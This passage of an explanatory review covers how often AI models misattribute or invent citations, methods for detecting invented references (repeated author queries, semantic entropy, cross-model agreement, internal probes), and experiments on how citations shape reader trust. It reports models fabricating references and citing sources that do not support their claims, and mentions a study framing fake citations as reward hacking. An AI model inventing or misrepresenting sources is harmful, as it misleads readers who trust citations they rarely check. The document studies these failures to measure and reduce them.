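
By that measure, 30.6% of citations misrepresented their source. In 24.5% of all citations, the page didn't contain the claim at all. The rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model.

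The models that represented their sources most accurately did not cite the most suitable ones. Seo and colleagues also scored whether each type of source suited the subject. For example, a personal blog might suit a cooking question but would not suit a medical one. Unsuitable sources made up 8.0% of GPT-5's citations and 30.1% of Claude Haiku's, but GPT-5 misrepresented 42.3% of its sources.

Models can give the same answer but differ in how well their citations support it. All ten models gave the same answer to a question about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately every time. Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of those citations did not support the claim.

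Differences between companies accounted for 88% of the variation in how accurately models represented their sources. How a model uses its search results still seems to matter. Perplexity's standard model misrepresented 34.1% of its sources. Its reasoning model, which used the same search system, misrepresented 18.0% and gave half as many citations.

A low failure rate per citation can still affect most answers. Claude Sonnet misrepresented 13.1% of its sources, but it averaged 12.7 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one failure. If every answer had that many citations and failures were independent, about 83% of answers would contain one. The failures therefore probably cluster in certain answers, although variation in the number of citations would also lower the percentage.

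The exact rates are uncertain. The researchers couldn't download the pages behind 36.8% of citations, and forums and blogs blocked them most often, so they consider their rates lower bounds. That is plausible for unsuitable sources, but it is less clear that the missing pages would be less likely than the others to support the sentences that cite them. GPT-4o-mini also judged each citation separately, so it might fault two sources, like Brandt and Ito, that support a sentence only together.

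With search on, misattribution is probably a bigger problem than invention. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses from ten older models and research agents had probably never existed. The two studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is rough.

### How often people misquote their sources

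Researchers have checked citations in medical journals since the 1980s. They call a mismatch between a claim and its source a *quotation error*, even if the author used no quotation marks. In an early study, one major error was a claim that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, which cited sources that never mention the syndrome. A minor error was writing "42 patients" where the source had "42 abscesses in 40 patients".

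*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 such studies and estimated that 25.4% of references involved an error and 11.9% involved a major one. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations, and estimated rates of 16.9% for all errors and 8.0% for major ones.

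The error rate was lower because the reviewers had changed the denominator from references to quotations, not because authors had become more careful. An article cites each of its references about 1.56 times on average, so one with 100 references has about 156 quotations. If 25 of those quotations are wrong, the rate is 25% per reference but 16% per quotation. Applying the new method to the 28 older studies gives 17.0%, and the 46 studies show no trend over time. Mogull's *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (2017) also counts errors per quotation and reports a rate of 14.5%.

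The true rate could be somewhat higher. The reviewers had to estimate the number of quotations in 22 of the 46 studies, and those studies averaged 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the other 24. Rates vary so much between studies that the reviewers expect a new study's rate to fall anywhere from 5% to 46%.

Some authors cite papers that they haven't read. Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury estimated in 2002 that only about 20% of citing authors read the original. In citations of one famous physics paper, they found 196 misprints but only 45 different ones. If every repeated misprint was copied from another reference list, at most 45 of those 196 authors, or 23%, had worked from the paper itself. The estimate assumes that anyone who copied a reference hadn't read the paper. Some probably read it and copied the reference to save time, so the share of readers may be higher.

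### Comparing models with people

On these figures, models with search misrepresent their sources nearly twice as often as medical authors do (30.6% against 16.9%), and they make claims that the source doesn't support at all about three times as often (24.5% against 8.0%). But the models were answering forum questions from web pages, and a language model judged the results, whereas the human figures come from edited journals and human judges. These systems probably cite less accurately than medical authors, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

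Comparing models with people on misattribution alone leaves out the most common failure of citations written from memory, which is that the reference can't be traced. People rarely invent a work, and Jergas and Baethge excluded untraceable references from their 2015 count. The same exclusion would remove more than half of the responses from the models that Topaz and colleagues tested. GPT-5.5 gave a verifiable reference in 75.8% of its responses in that test. If it misattributed those papers at the human rate of 16.9%, it would supply a real, supporting source about 63% of the time, compared with 83% for an author whose references all exist. No one has measured GPT-5.5's actual misattribution rate.

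Models may also copy some of their misattributions from human writing. A model that has never seen the text of Hartwell's trial can learn what the trial supposedly found from articles that cite it. If several of those articles credit the trial with a benefit it didn't find, the model may repeat the error while giving the trial's bibliographic details correctly. Baethge and Jergas raise the same concern, that AI trained on the written record could pass on the quotation errors already in it.

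## Telling a model's real references from its invented ones

A model that declined requests at random would withhold the same share of real references as invented ones. It needs a signal that differs between the two to decline selectively or to attach an accurate confidence level to a reference. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have withheld several real references for each invention it avoided, so it either had no strong signal or hadn't learned to use one.

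### Asking whether a work exists or who wrote it

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, compared *direct* follow-up questions, about whether a work with a given title exists, with *indirect* ones, about who wrote it. They took the idea from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask for open descriptions. A model can easily answer "yes" ten times about a paper that doesn't exist, but it is less likely to make up the same authors each time.

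The team asked the direct question ten times and used the share of answers containing "yes" as the score. They tried three wordings. One asked only whether the reference existed, another added that a language model had produced it, and the last also showed other references for comparison.

The indirect method has more steps:

1. Give the model only the title, in a new session, and ask for the authors.
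2. Do this three times, with enough randomness that the answers can differ.
3. Ask the model how much the names overlap in each pair of answers, from 0 to 100%. An answer that isn't a list of authors scores 0.
4. Average the three overlaps, and accept the reference if the average is above a chosen cut-off.

The sessions have to be separate because, in a single conversation, the first list would be part of the model's input and the model could copy it.

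Suppose a model has cited the imaginary napping paper, and three new sessions produce these authors:

| Session | Authors |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hartwell, Osei, Lindqvist |
| 2 | Hartwell, Moreau, Lindqvist |
| 3 | Hartwell, Osei, Tanaka |

Lists 1 and 2 share two of their three names, as do lists 1 and 3. Lists 2 and 3 share only Hartwell. The score is (2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3, or about 0.56.

A model that had memorised the paper would give the same author list each time and score 1, and one with no information about it would probably score close to 0. A score of 0.56 is hard to interpret. Hartwell may have written the paper with co-authors whose names the model can't reproduce, which is the usual pattern when models cite real papers. Or Hartwell may just be the name that appears most often in text about naps.

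To test both methods, the team asked each of six models for five works on each of 200 computer science topics. They counted a title as real if Bing found an exact match. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each got the same result as Bing on at least 99.

The team summarised the results with the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen real reference higher than a randomly chosen invented one, with ties counting as half. A perfect method has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has an AUC of 0.5. Because the AUC covers every possible cut-off, it doesn't show how many invented references pass at any particular one.

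With GPT-4, the indirect question had an AUC of 0.878, slightly below the 0.887 of the plainest direct question. The indirect question did better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Averaging the two kinds of score gave the best result for every model, but neither kind of question worked well on the smaller ones.

These figures are historical, since all six models are now more than three years old. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles in this test. Agrawal and colleagues also point out that anyone who only wants to detect invented references would do better to check a publication index.

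### Later models and stated confidence

More recent results for direct questions are much worse. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, nearly all from 2025, whether each of 100 references from published papers was accurate. Half of the references were valid. On average, the models accepted 30% of the valid references and rejected 46% of the invalid ones, for an overall accuracy of 38%. Only Baidu's ERNIE did better than chance, at 56%. It rejected every invalid reference, but also 44 of the 50 valid ones.

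This was a harder task than the one in 2023. The models judged other people's references, and the title, authors, year and venue all had to be right. The valid references may also have been unusually obscure, because Xu and colleagues took them from the references they had checked by hand, most of which their program had first flagged as doubtful. The result is therefore good evidence against using a model to check a bibliography, but weaker evidence about whether a model can recognise references it invented itself.

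Asking a model how confident it is doesn't work well either. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), a test on Saudi and European data protection law, models gave fabricated citations an average confidence of 0.91 and correct answers 0.95. They gave 91.1% of the fabrications a confidence of at least 0.8, so a cut-off high enough to remove most fabrications would also remove many correct answers.

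*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence was higher for fabrications than for correct answers. Across four families of open models, the AUC ranged from 0.28 to 0.36, so in a random pair of one correct and one fabricated answer, the fabricated one had the higher confidence about two times in three. A user could get a moderately useful signal from these models by reversing the scores, but reversing them in the legal test would have made them less useful, because correct answers there had slightly higher confidence.

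None of these later studies repeats the author test. That test could still work even if a model's reports of its confidence are unreliable, because the model may name the same authors each time only for papers it has memorised.

### Comparing answers by meaning

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, extended the idea of repeated questions to answers of any kind. A comparison of wording would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Their method puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. If *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*, the *semantic entropy* is:

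$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\,\log_2 p(c)$$

The entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as their meanings vary more. In the napping example, no two complete author lists match, so each forms its own group. The entropy is log<sub>2</sub> 3, or 1.58 bits, the maximum for three answers. If the question had asked only for the first author, all three answers would have been "Hartwell" and the entropy would have been zero. For whole author lists, the overlap score seems more useful because it gives credit for a partial match.

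Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on open models available at the time, with ten answers per question. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and question set. The average was 0.691 for a version based on wording and 0.698 for a method similar to a direct question, which used the probability the model gave the word "True" when asked about its own answer.

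They didn't test references, but their method could help with questions whose answers aren't names. Someone could ask the model ten times what Hartwell's trial found and check whether the answers agree in meaning. This might show whether the model has learned anything about the trial beyond its title. Agreement would still be weak evidence, because someone who had seen only a title about napping and recall could guess that naps improve recall.

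The team did something similar with biographies that GPT-4 had written. They split the text into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and asked GPT-4 those questions again. A reference could be checked the same way, field by field. Years might cause false alarms for papers that also exist as preprints, because the two versions can have different years. In one of the team's examples, the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

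### Works that several runs or models name

A reader can also skip the follow-up questions and check which references come up again. Naser tried this with models from 2024 to 2026. When one model gave the same title in at least two of three runs, the title matched a real work 88.9% of the time. When three or more models gave the same title, it matched 95.6% of the time. Most of the benefit came from the second model, since titles given by exactly two models matched 87.4% of the time.

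Naser calls the 95.6% a 5.8-fold improvement over trusting a single model, which implies a baseline of about 16.5%, but 58.3% of all the references in the audit matched a real work.

The 16.5% is the match rate for titles that only one model gave. These are the titles that the filter removes, not the full list a user would have had without it. The calculation also counts each distinct title once, however many times it appeared. Suppose ten models all name the same 20 real papers and between them invent 80 titles that appear once each. Then 71% of the 280 references are real, compared with 20% of the 100 distinct titles and none of the titles that only one model gave.

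A match rate of 95.6% is about 1.6 times the audit's overall 58.3%, though the comparison is loose because one figure counts references and the other counts titles. The 16.5% is probably too low, since Naser's matching rule rejected many real papers and a slightly garbled version of a real title would usually count as one that only a single model gave.

The agreement figures may be too high for a different reason. If they include answers in which models picked papers from a supplied list, some models agreed because they were given the same list.

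Models from the same developer also tend to give the same titles. Of all the distinct titles that GPT-5-mini or GPT-5-nano gave, 54% came from both. For most pairs of models, the share was 15% to 25%. Agreement between models from different companies is therefore probably better evidence that a reference is real than agreement between models from the same company.

Xu and colleagues measured repetition separately, as 1 minus the ratio of distinct titles to total citations. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for real references and 0.04 for invented ones, so it rarely repeated an invention. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.58 and 0.23. The four models with the lowest rates of invention (DeepSeek-V3.1, GLM-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Max) also repeated their inventions most. Repetition may therefore be less useful for telling real references from invented ones in models that invent fewer references.

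Some of that pattern could come from real papers that the checker failed to find and so counted as invented. These would recur as other real papers do, and they would make up a larger share of the supposed inventions from a model that rarely invents references.

### Clues in the text of a reference

Naser also trained a classifier to tell real references from invented ones by their text alone. It used 27 features, such as title length, the number of authors and whether the reference included a DOI. The best version had an AUC of 0.876. When Naser trained it on references from nine models and tested it on those from the tenth, the average AUC was 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

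The most useful features concerned the authors and the year. References that Naser classed as invented listed slightly fewer authors than the confirmed ones and were about a year more recent on average. Only 5% included "et al.", compared with 22% of the confirmed ones.

These results are probably weaker evidence about invention than they appear. More than half of the references that Naser labelled as invented came from the middle band of match scores and were probably real, so the classifier learned from many wrong labels. The scores also depended partly on the authors and the year, so a real paper with missing authors was more likely to be labelled as invented. The classifier may have partly learned to predict low match scores.

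Testing on an unseen model doesn't solve this problem, because the same rule labelled that model's references too. The ten models also answered questions on the same topics and often cited the same papers, so the same reference could appear in both the training and test data. A fairer test would use new topics and human-checked labels.

### Signals inside the model

A developer can also look at a model's internal activity while it writes a reference. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) did this with Tülu-3-8B, a small open model, using *probes*, which are simple classifiers that take internal activity as input.

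Naboulsi trained one probe on 4,026 true and false statements about general knowledge. It separated other statements of that kind with an AUC of 0.947, but its AUC on the model's citations was 0.434, no better than chance. A second probe, trained on about half of the citations and tested on citations from other questions, reached an AUC of 0.886. The model's activity evidently differed between real and invented citations, but not in the same way as between true and false statements.

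The second probe might have detected only which questions were hard. To check this, Naboulsi estimated how readily the base model would cite anything in answer to each question. A probe trained on that estimate barely separated real citations from invented ones (0.522). The estimate had only five possible values, so it may have missed some differences in difficulty. Naboulsi also cautions that the result doesn't show that the model "knows" a citation is fake.

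*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal activity shows whether it is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. That would be enough to detect many invented references, because the model produces them when it has nothing to recall. But a reference that blends well-known works could look like genuine recall, and the paper finds that errors of this kind are more common on popular topics. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that having a model reason step by step before it answers can weaken existing detection methods. Many current models reason this way by default, so a probe of internal activity would need testing under those conditions.

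### Consistent inventions and obscure papers

Every method based on agreement assumes that a model's inventions vary from one answer to the next, but some don't. In the test by Agrawal and colleagues, GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. When asked three times who wrote it, GPT-4 named Hillier and Lieberman each time. They wrote a real textbook, *Introduction to Operations Research*, and the invented title was close enough to produce the same names.

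Legal citations show a similar pattern. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* found that models wrongly cited Article 13 of the Saudi law 12 times and Article 7 ten times, in response to many unrelated questions, some of which had no correct answer. Asking again or trying another model might well have produced the same article. Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't detect errors that a model makes consistently.

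Agreement is also more likely for famous works. In Naser's audit, the median confirmed reference had between about 360 and 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while the typical paper in those fields had 50 to 100. The titles that recurred most in Xu and colleagues' test included standard works such as the U-Net paper on medical image analysis. If a real paper has only 20 citations, a model is less likely to name it twice or recall its authors.

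Any filter therefore involves a trade-off between *precision*, the share of accepted references that are real, and *coverage*, the share of the model's real references that the filter accepts. Agrawal and colleagues printed the indirect scores for random samples of 30 real and 30 invented titles from each of two models. Weighting those samples by how often each model invented titles overall gives these rough estimates:

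| Accept a title if | GPT-4 precision | GPT-4 coverage | ChatGPT precision | ChatGPT coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model names it | 53% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| The author lists overlap at all | 89% | 93% | 68% | 73% |
| The average overlap is at least 50% | 89% | 70% | 92% | 57% |
| The author lists all match | 96% | 63% | 88% | 37% |

The samples are so small that one more perfect score among GPT-4's invented titles would have lowered the 96% to about 92%. Still, rejecting titles with no overlap removed most of GPT-4's invented works and few of its real ones. Requiring the lists to match completely then removed almost a third of the remaining real works.

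For ChatGPT, the strictest rule did worse on both measures than the rule before it. One invented title had a perfect score, so no cut-off could remove it. Raising the cut-off only removed real works. Eight of ChatGPT's 30 real titles scored zero, including *Handbook of Imaging Materials* and *Advanced Logic Synthesis*, while *Python for Data Analysis* scored 1.

Someone who asks a model for references has probably already heard of the standard textbook. An obscure paper would be more useful to them, but a strict filter for invented references is more likely to discard it.

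## Testing what readers infer from a citation

Any filter lets some invented references through, and the harm they do depends on what readers infer from them. Researchers can study these inferences by showing people the same answer with different citations, or with none.

### Trust, reliance and checking

An experimenter could show four groups of people the sentence about naps and word recall. The first group would see no reference, the second a real trial that supports the sentence, the third a real paper about something else, and the fourth a fabricated reference. Some people in each group should see a false version of the sentence, because believing a true one isn't a mistake.

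The experimenter can then measure trust, reliance and checking. A trust rating records how much people say they believe the answer. Reliance is whether they adopt it, for instance as their own reply to a quiz question, and overreliance is adopting a wrong answer. Checking is whether they inspect the source. Each needs its own measurement because a reader might think an answer looks well supported, then open the paper, find that naps made no difference and reject the answer.

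Sohn, Hong and Park tried much of this design on six people in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*. Their chatbot gave wrong answers to half of the quiz questions, and a "View Source" button led either to a page that matched the answer or to a working page on an unrelated subject. When people pressed the button, they adopted 58% of the answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

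The pilot is too small to support conclusions, and its totals look odd. They imply that people who didn't press the button adopted about 99% of answers with an unrelated source but only 62% of answers with a matching one, even though these people presumably couldn't tell the two kinds of source apart.

### Numbered links that few people inspected

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) measured how much people said they trusted answers and whether they checked the citations, but not reliance. In March 2024, they had 303 people type ten questions of their own into a website. The site sent each question to ChatGPT and showed up to three sentences of the reply, with zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number, and its web address appeared only when someone held the mouse over it.

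The site found the links by searching Google for pages related to the finished answer. The team doesn't report checking whether those pages supported the answer. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the site instead picked links at random from those it had found for other people's questions.

On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Adding a single citation raised trust by about 0.16 standard deviations, a small effect, and the difference between one citation and five could easily be chance. Trust was also 0.37 points higher for factual questions than for other questions, a difference similar to the effect of adding one citation.

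### Whether random citations raised trust

The abstract reports that trust rose even when the citations were random. The evidence for this is weak. It comes from a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant:

$$\text{trust} = 8.250 + 0.394\,C - 0.268\,R + \dots$$

Here *C* is 1 if the answer had citations, *R* is 1 if they were random, and the dots stand for terms such as age and education. Both the *C* and *R* terms apply to an answer with random citations, so its predicted gain over an answer with no citations is 0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126 points.

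Ding and colleagues report no test of that gain. Even if every rating were independent, the gain's standard error would be about 0.105, and a gap that large would arise by chance nearly a quarter of the time. The only direct comparison they report is between answers whose random links people had inspected, which averaged 7.55, and answers with no citation, which averaged 7.73 (P = 0.38).

The ratings weren't independent, either. Each person gave ten, and some people rate everything highly. The published code treats the 3,040 ratings as if they came from 3,040 people, so the standard errors are probably too small.

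The two coefficients also fit the averages poorly. Of the people who saw citations, 44% saw random ones, so the coefficients imply an average gain of 0.394 − 0.44 × 0.268 = 0.28 points across this group. The actual gain was 0.41. The adjustments for age, education and so on might explain some of the difference. Another possible explanation is that some of the no-citation group were also labelled "random", since the paper describes a design that crosses all three citation counts with both link types. The −0.268 would then partly reflect differences between people who saw no links at all.

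A penalty for random links would be surprising anyway, because people rarely inspected citations. They hovered over one in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and without hovering, random and valid links looked the same. If people inspected both types equally often, each inspection of a random link would have had to lower trust by nearly 3 points to produce the penalty. But trust in the inspected answers with random links averaged only about 0.6 points lower than in cited answers in general.

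Random and valid citations therefore probably had much the same effect on people who didn't inspect them. If a citation number alone raises trust, it should do so whatever address it links to. That makes the claim in the abstract plausible, but the experiment is poor evidence that readers don't care whether a source is relevant, because most participants never saw what the source was.

People were more likely to check citations when answers had more of them. Of those who saw one citation per answer, 25% hovered over a citation at least once during the experiment, compared with 58% of those who saw five. People also gave lower ratings to the answers they inspected. The team interprets this as support for the idea that people monitor what they don't trust, but the data can't show whether doubt led to hovering or the reverse. Discovering a random link had no clear effect on how the same person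 rated the next three answers.

### One bad link among several

Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment for *Human Trust in AI Search*, with 4,927 adults in the United States in March and April 2024. They collected Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable references, and another of 814 saw the same text without them. People rated each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. The trust score was the average of the five ratings, with the bias rating reversed.

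According to the supplement, references raised the trust score by 0.091 points, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is less than half the effect of a single citation in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. References also raised people's willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121 points out of 7. The effect on trust was larger among people without a college degree.

Each person rated nine answers, so repeated ratings are a problem here too. The main analysis gives a P value below 0.001 for the effect on trust. Li and Aral also ran a stricter test. They randomly reassigned the group labels 500 times and counted how often the difference was at least as large as the one they had observed. This test gave a P value of 0.030, which implies a standard error about twice the published one.

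If Ding and colleagues' published standard errors are too small by the same factor, the overall effect of having a citation is still just significant (P of about 0.03), but the penalty for random links is no longer significant (P of about 0.12).

Li and Aral write in their abstract that references increase trust "even when those links and citations are incorrect or hallucinated". But they changed only one link in each invalid version of an answer. They prepared invalid versions for seven of the nine questions. The changed link was broken in five of these and led to an irrelevant page in two. Each person in the references group saw a bad link in three of the seven answers.

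A bad link lowered the trust score by 0.021 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 points lower to 0.01 points higher. So a single bad link didn't cancel the benefit of having references, although it might have removed up to half of it. The experiment can't show what happens when every link is bad, as when an answer's only reference is fabricated.

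People gave little sign of noticing the bad links. They spent about as long on those answers as on the others and clicked about as often. The study counted every click on the page, including clicks on the rating buttons, so it doesn't show how often people opened a source. The group with references made about one more click for every three answers than the group without them, and spent six more seconds on each answer.

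The experiment also included an answer that Google itself had got wrong. Its answer about fighting inflation included raising government spending and cutting taxes, and it cited an article on how governments fight *deflation*. Li and Aral excluded this answer from the comparison of valid and invalid links because it had no valid version. Inflation was one of only three subjects on which references significantly raised trust, along with civilian oversight of the police and jobs replaced by AI. This is one result out of nine and might not hold up in a repeat, but it is the experiment's closest evidence that an unsuitable source can make a faulty answer more believable.

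### Sources that could correct a wrong answer

An answer may deserve a higher trust score if it is right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured reliance in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* to find out whether sources help people reject wrong answers. In August 2024 they gave 308 people eight hard factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from a made-up assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time.

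Some replies included an explanation, some had three clickable sources, and others had both or neither. The researchers told people not to search the web themselves. All the sources were real and relevant, and most of what they said seemed to be accurate. The table shows how often people gave the right answer:

| What Theta's reply included | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
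| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Each question had only two possible answers, so everyone who answered incorrectly when Theta was wrong had adopted its answer. Sources lowered this overreliance from 78.2% to 68.2% without an explanation, and from 82.8% to 76.9% with one. When Theta was right, sources appeared to help people slightly, but that increase alone wasn't statistically significant. The effect of sources did differ significantly between Theta's right and wrong answers.

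When a wrong reply had no explanation, adding sources made people less likely to adopt it but raised their rating of its justification from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. An experimenter who had collected only the ratings would have concluded that the sources were misleading people.

In written comments, 29 people reported going against Theta when it gave no sources, and one called the lack of links "a red flag". This reaction helps when the answer is wrong, but it could also lead readers to reject a correct answer from an assistant that honestly gave no reference.

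The best format depends on how often the assistant is right. If the percentages in the table held at other levels of accuracy, people would answer correctly more often with sources and an explanation than with sources alone when the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time. With an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would answer correctly in 74% of cases with both, 69% with sources alone and 63% with the answer alone. An explanation would still make them more likely to accept the assistant's wrong answers.

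### Who opened the sources

People in the online experiment clicked on a source in 25.8% of the cases that included sources. Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on one, while 45 did so every time and accounted for more than half of the cases with a click.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but did not open them and 19.5% for people who had none. The comparison may overstate the benefit of opening sources, because people who open them may also be more careful in other ways. Most people who opened a source for a wrong reply still adopted the wrong answer.

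Before that experiment, Kim and colleagues had watched 16 people use ChatGPT over video calls while describing their thoughts aloud. The participants checked sources in 30 of the 47 cases (63.8%) where ChatGPT provided any. One question was about doubling the grains of rice on each square of a Go board. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until they found the mistake by checking the sources. In four of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer.

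A researcher was watching these participants, and in the second half of each session they had a list of suggested prompts that included asking for sources. The online figure is therefore probably closer to ordinary behaviour. But it is also biased, because people paid a fixed fee to finish a survey have little reason to spend extra time on it. Someone with a real medical question might check more.

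People's own accounts suggest more checking than either online experiment recorded. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 regular users of AI chatbots in the United States, and 94.7% said they verified some but not all of the responses they got. Reviewing the sources the chatbot provided was among the most common methods. Someone who checks one answer in twenty could truthfully say the same, so the survey is consistent with the low rates of hovering and clicking. For the same reason, a designer can't use such a survey to predict how often readers will notice a bad reference.

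In the interviews before the survey, some people explained why they don't always check sources. One said that reading the source was extra work and that they would probably skip it if rushed. Several preferred designs that quoted the relevant passage beside the answer, which would make checking easier. A model without search can't reliably supply such a passage.

### Political answers and screenshots

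Two other experiments found no clear effect of citations on trust. In *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025), researchers showed people screenshots of a chatbot's answers on six divisive subjects, including abortion, gun laws and immigration. They had told the chatbot to answer as a Democrat, a Republican or an independent, and to include either three citations or none. The analysis covered 66 people who described themselves as liberal or conservative.

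Citations made no significant difference to trust, but people trusted the chatbot less when its answer challenged their politics. On 7-point scales, trust in its competence was 0.55 points lower, and trust in its morality 0.97 points lower, when it disagreed with them than when it agreed. Moderate answers scored about as well as answers that agreed with the reader.

With only 66 people, the study could easily have missed an effect of 0.09 points. But in the larger experiment, Li and Aral also found no significant effect of references on trust in answers about gun control, immigration, healthcare or climate change, and the political study covered much the same subjects. Readers who already have a firm opinion may give little weight to a citation, or may distrust the source along with the answer.

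Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people in June 2025. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Beneath it, some people saw icons representing sources, while others saw various indicators of the chatbot's confidence or nothing.

Before people learned whether the answer was right, those who saw the source icons trusted it more than those who saw a confidence percentage. The paper reports no significant difference in trust between those who saw the source icons and those who saw no indicator. Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, and correctness had a very large one.

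This null result is also weak evidence against a small effect. The published statistics imply that only about 1,040 people saw either the source icons alone or no indicator. A comparison of that size would usually miss an effect of 0.07 standard deviations. A row of icons in a screenshot may also seem less convincing than a working link.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the five larger experiments. The teams measured different outcomes, and readers could learn something by opening the source in only some of the experiments.

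| Experiment | What readers could inspect | What the team measured | Effect of adding citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | A web address, by hovering | Trust, 1 to 10 | 0.37 points higher with one, 0.44 with five |
| Li and Aral | Web pages, by clicking | Trust, 1 to 7 | 0.09 points higher |
| *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* | Nothing beyond the screenshot | Trust, 1 to 7 | No significant difference |
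| Warren and colleagues | Nothing beyond the screenshot | Trust, 1 to 5 | No significant difference |
| Kim and colleagues | Web pages, by clicking | Adoption of wrong answers | 10 percentage points lower without an explanation, 6 with one |

A citation that readers don't open can influence them only by its presence, which seems to raise their trust slightly. Once they open it, the content matters too. Readers could use the sources that Kim and colleagues supplied to correct a wrong answer because those sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Readers who opened a random link in the experiment by Ding and colleagues could learn at most that something was wrong with the citation, not whether the answer was right.

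So citations probably raise trust a little on average, at least on subjects where readers don't already hold strong views. The best estimate is the 0.07 standard deviations that Li and Aral found, because they compared the most people with and without references. It is less certain that a citation raises trust regardless of its quality. The gain for random citations in the experiment by Ding and colleagues could be due to chance, and Li and Aral tested bad links only alongside good ones. The main reason to expect a similar effect from a fabricated reference is that most readers don't check references, and a fabricated one looks like any other unless they do.

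A fabricated reference can't provide the benefit that Kim and colleagues found, because there is no paper to contradict a wrong answer. At most, readers might become suspicious when they can't find it. One participant in the think-aloud study became less confident after some links failed to open or were irrelevant. But Li and Aral saw no drop in trust when they separately analysed the answers that had a broken link, presumably because few people tried the link.

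### Whether readers think the system looked anything up

A trust rating combines several beliefs. Someone who trusts the napping answer more because of its reference may think that the paper exists, that it supports the sentence, that the assistant read it, or some combination. None of the five teams measured these beliefs separately, so the best evidence on them comes from a few remarks in interviews.

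Two of the 16 people in the think-aloud study treated sources as a sign of how ChatGPT had reached its answer. One said a citation implies "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". This is very close to what Wallat and colleagues call a faithful citation, where the cited document influenced the statement. This participant had technical knowledge of language models, so the inference isn't limited to beginners. Three others with similar knowledge firmly rejected the idea that ChatGPT could explain how it reached its answers.

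In the interviews by Warren and colleagues, a 17-year-old who used AI weekly said that a link makes "it seem like they actually went in and did research to formulate this answer". The interviewers showed people a design with a button marked "Researched", which may have suggested the wording. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this belief is, but this person held it even after following links from a chatbot to websites that didn't exist.

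The belief that the answer came from its sources would have been false in at least two of the experiments. Ding and colleagues searched for links after ChatGPT had written the answer. Kim and colleagues combined explanations from ChatGPT with sources from Perplexity, an AI search engine, to make Theta's answers. They also told participants that Theta was connected to the internet. Both teams could have asked participants whether they thought the answer came from the sources and compared the replies with how the answer was produced, but neither reports doing so.

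The belief can also be false in ordinary use, since assistants sometimes cite links from memory even when they search. Amani and colleagues found that invented links made up only 1% to 2% of citations. The cited links, especially those from memory, tended to lead to more popular websites than the search results did overall. Several of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed judged sources by reputation, so a link that the assistant recalled without opening could look more trustworthy to them than one it found by searching.

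All five experiments used links, numbers or icons, whereas a model without search may write out authors, a title, a journal and a year. It isn't clear how well the results apply to references like these. Readers can't open a written reference with one click, so they would probably check it less often. The scholarly format might impress some readers more than a web address does, while others might skip over it.

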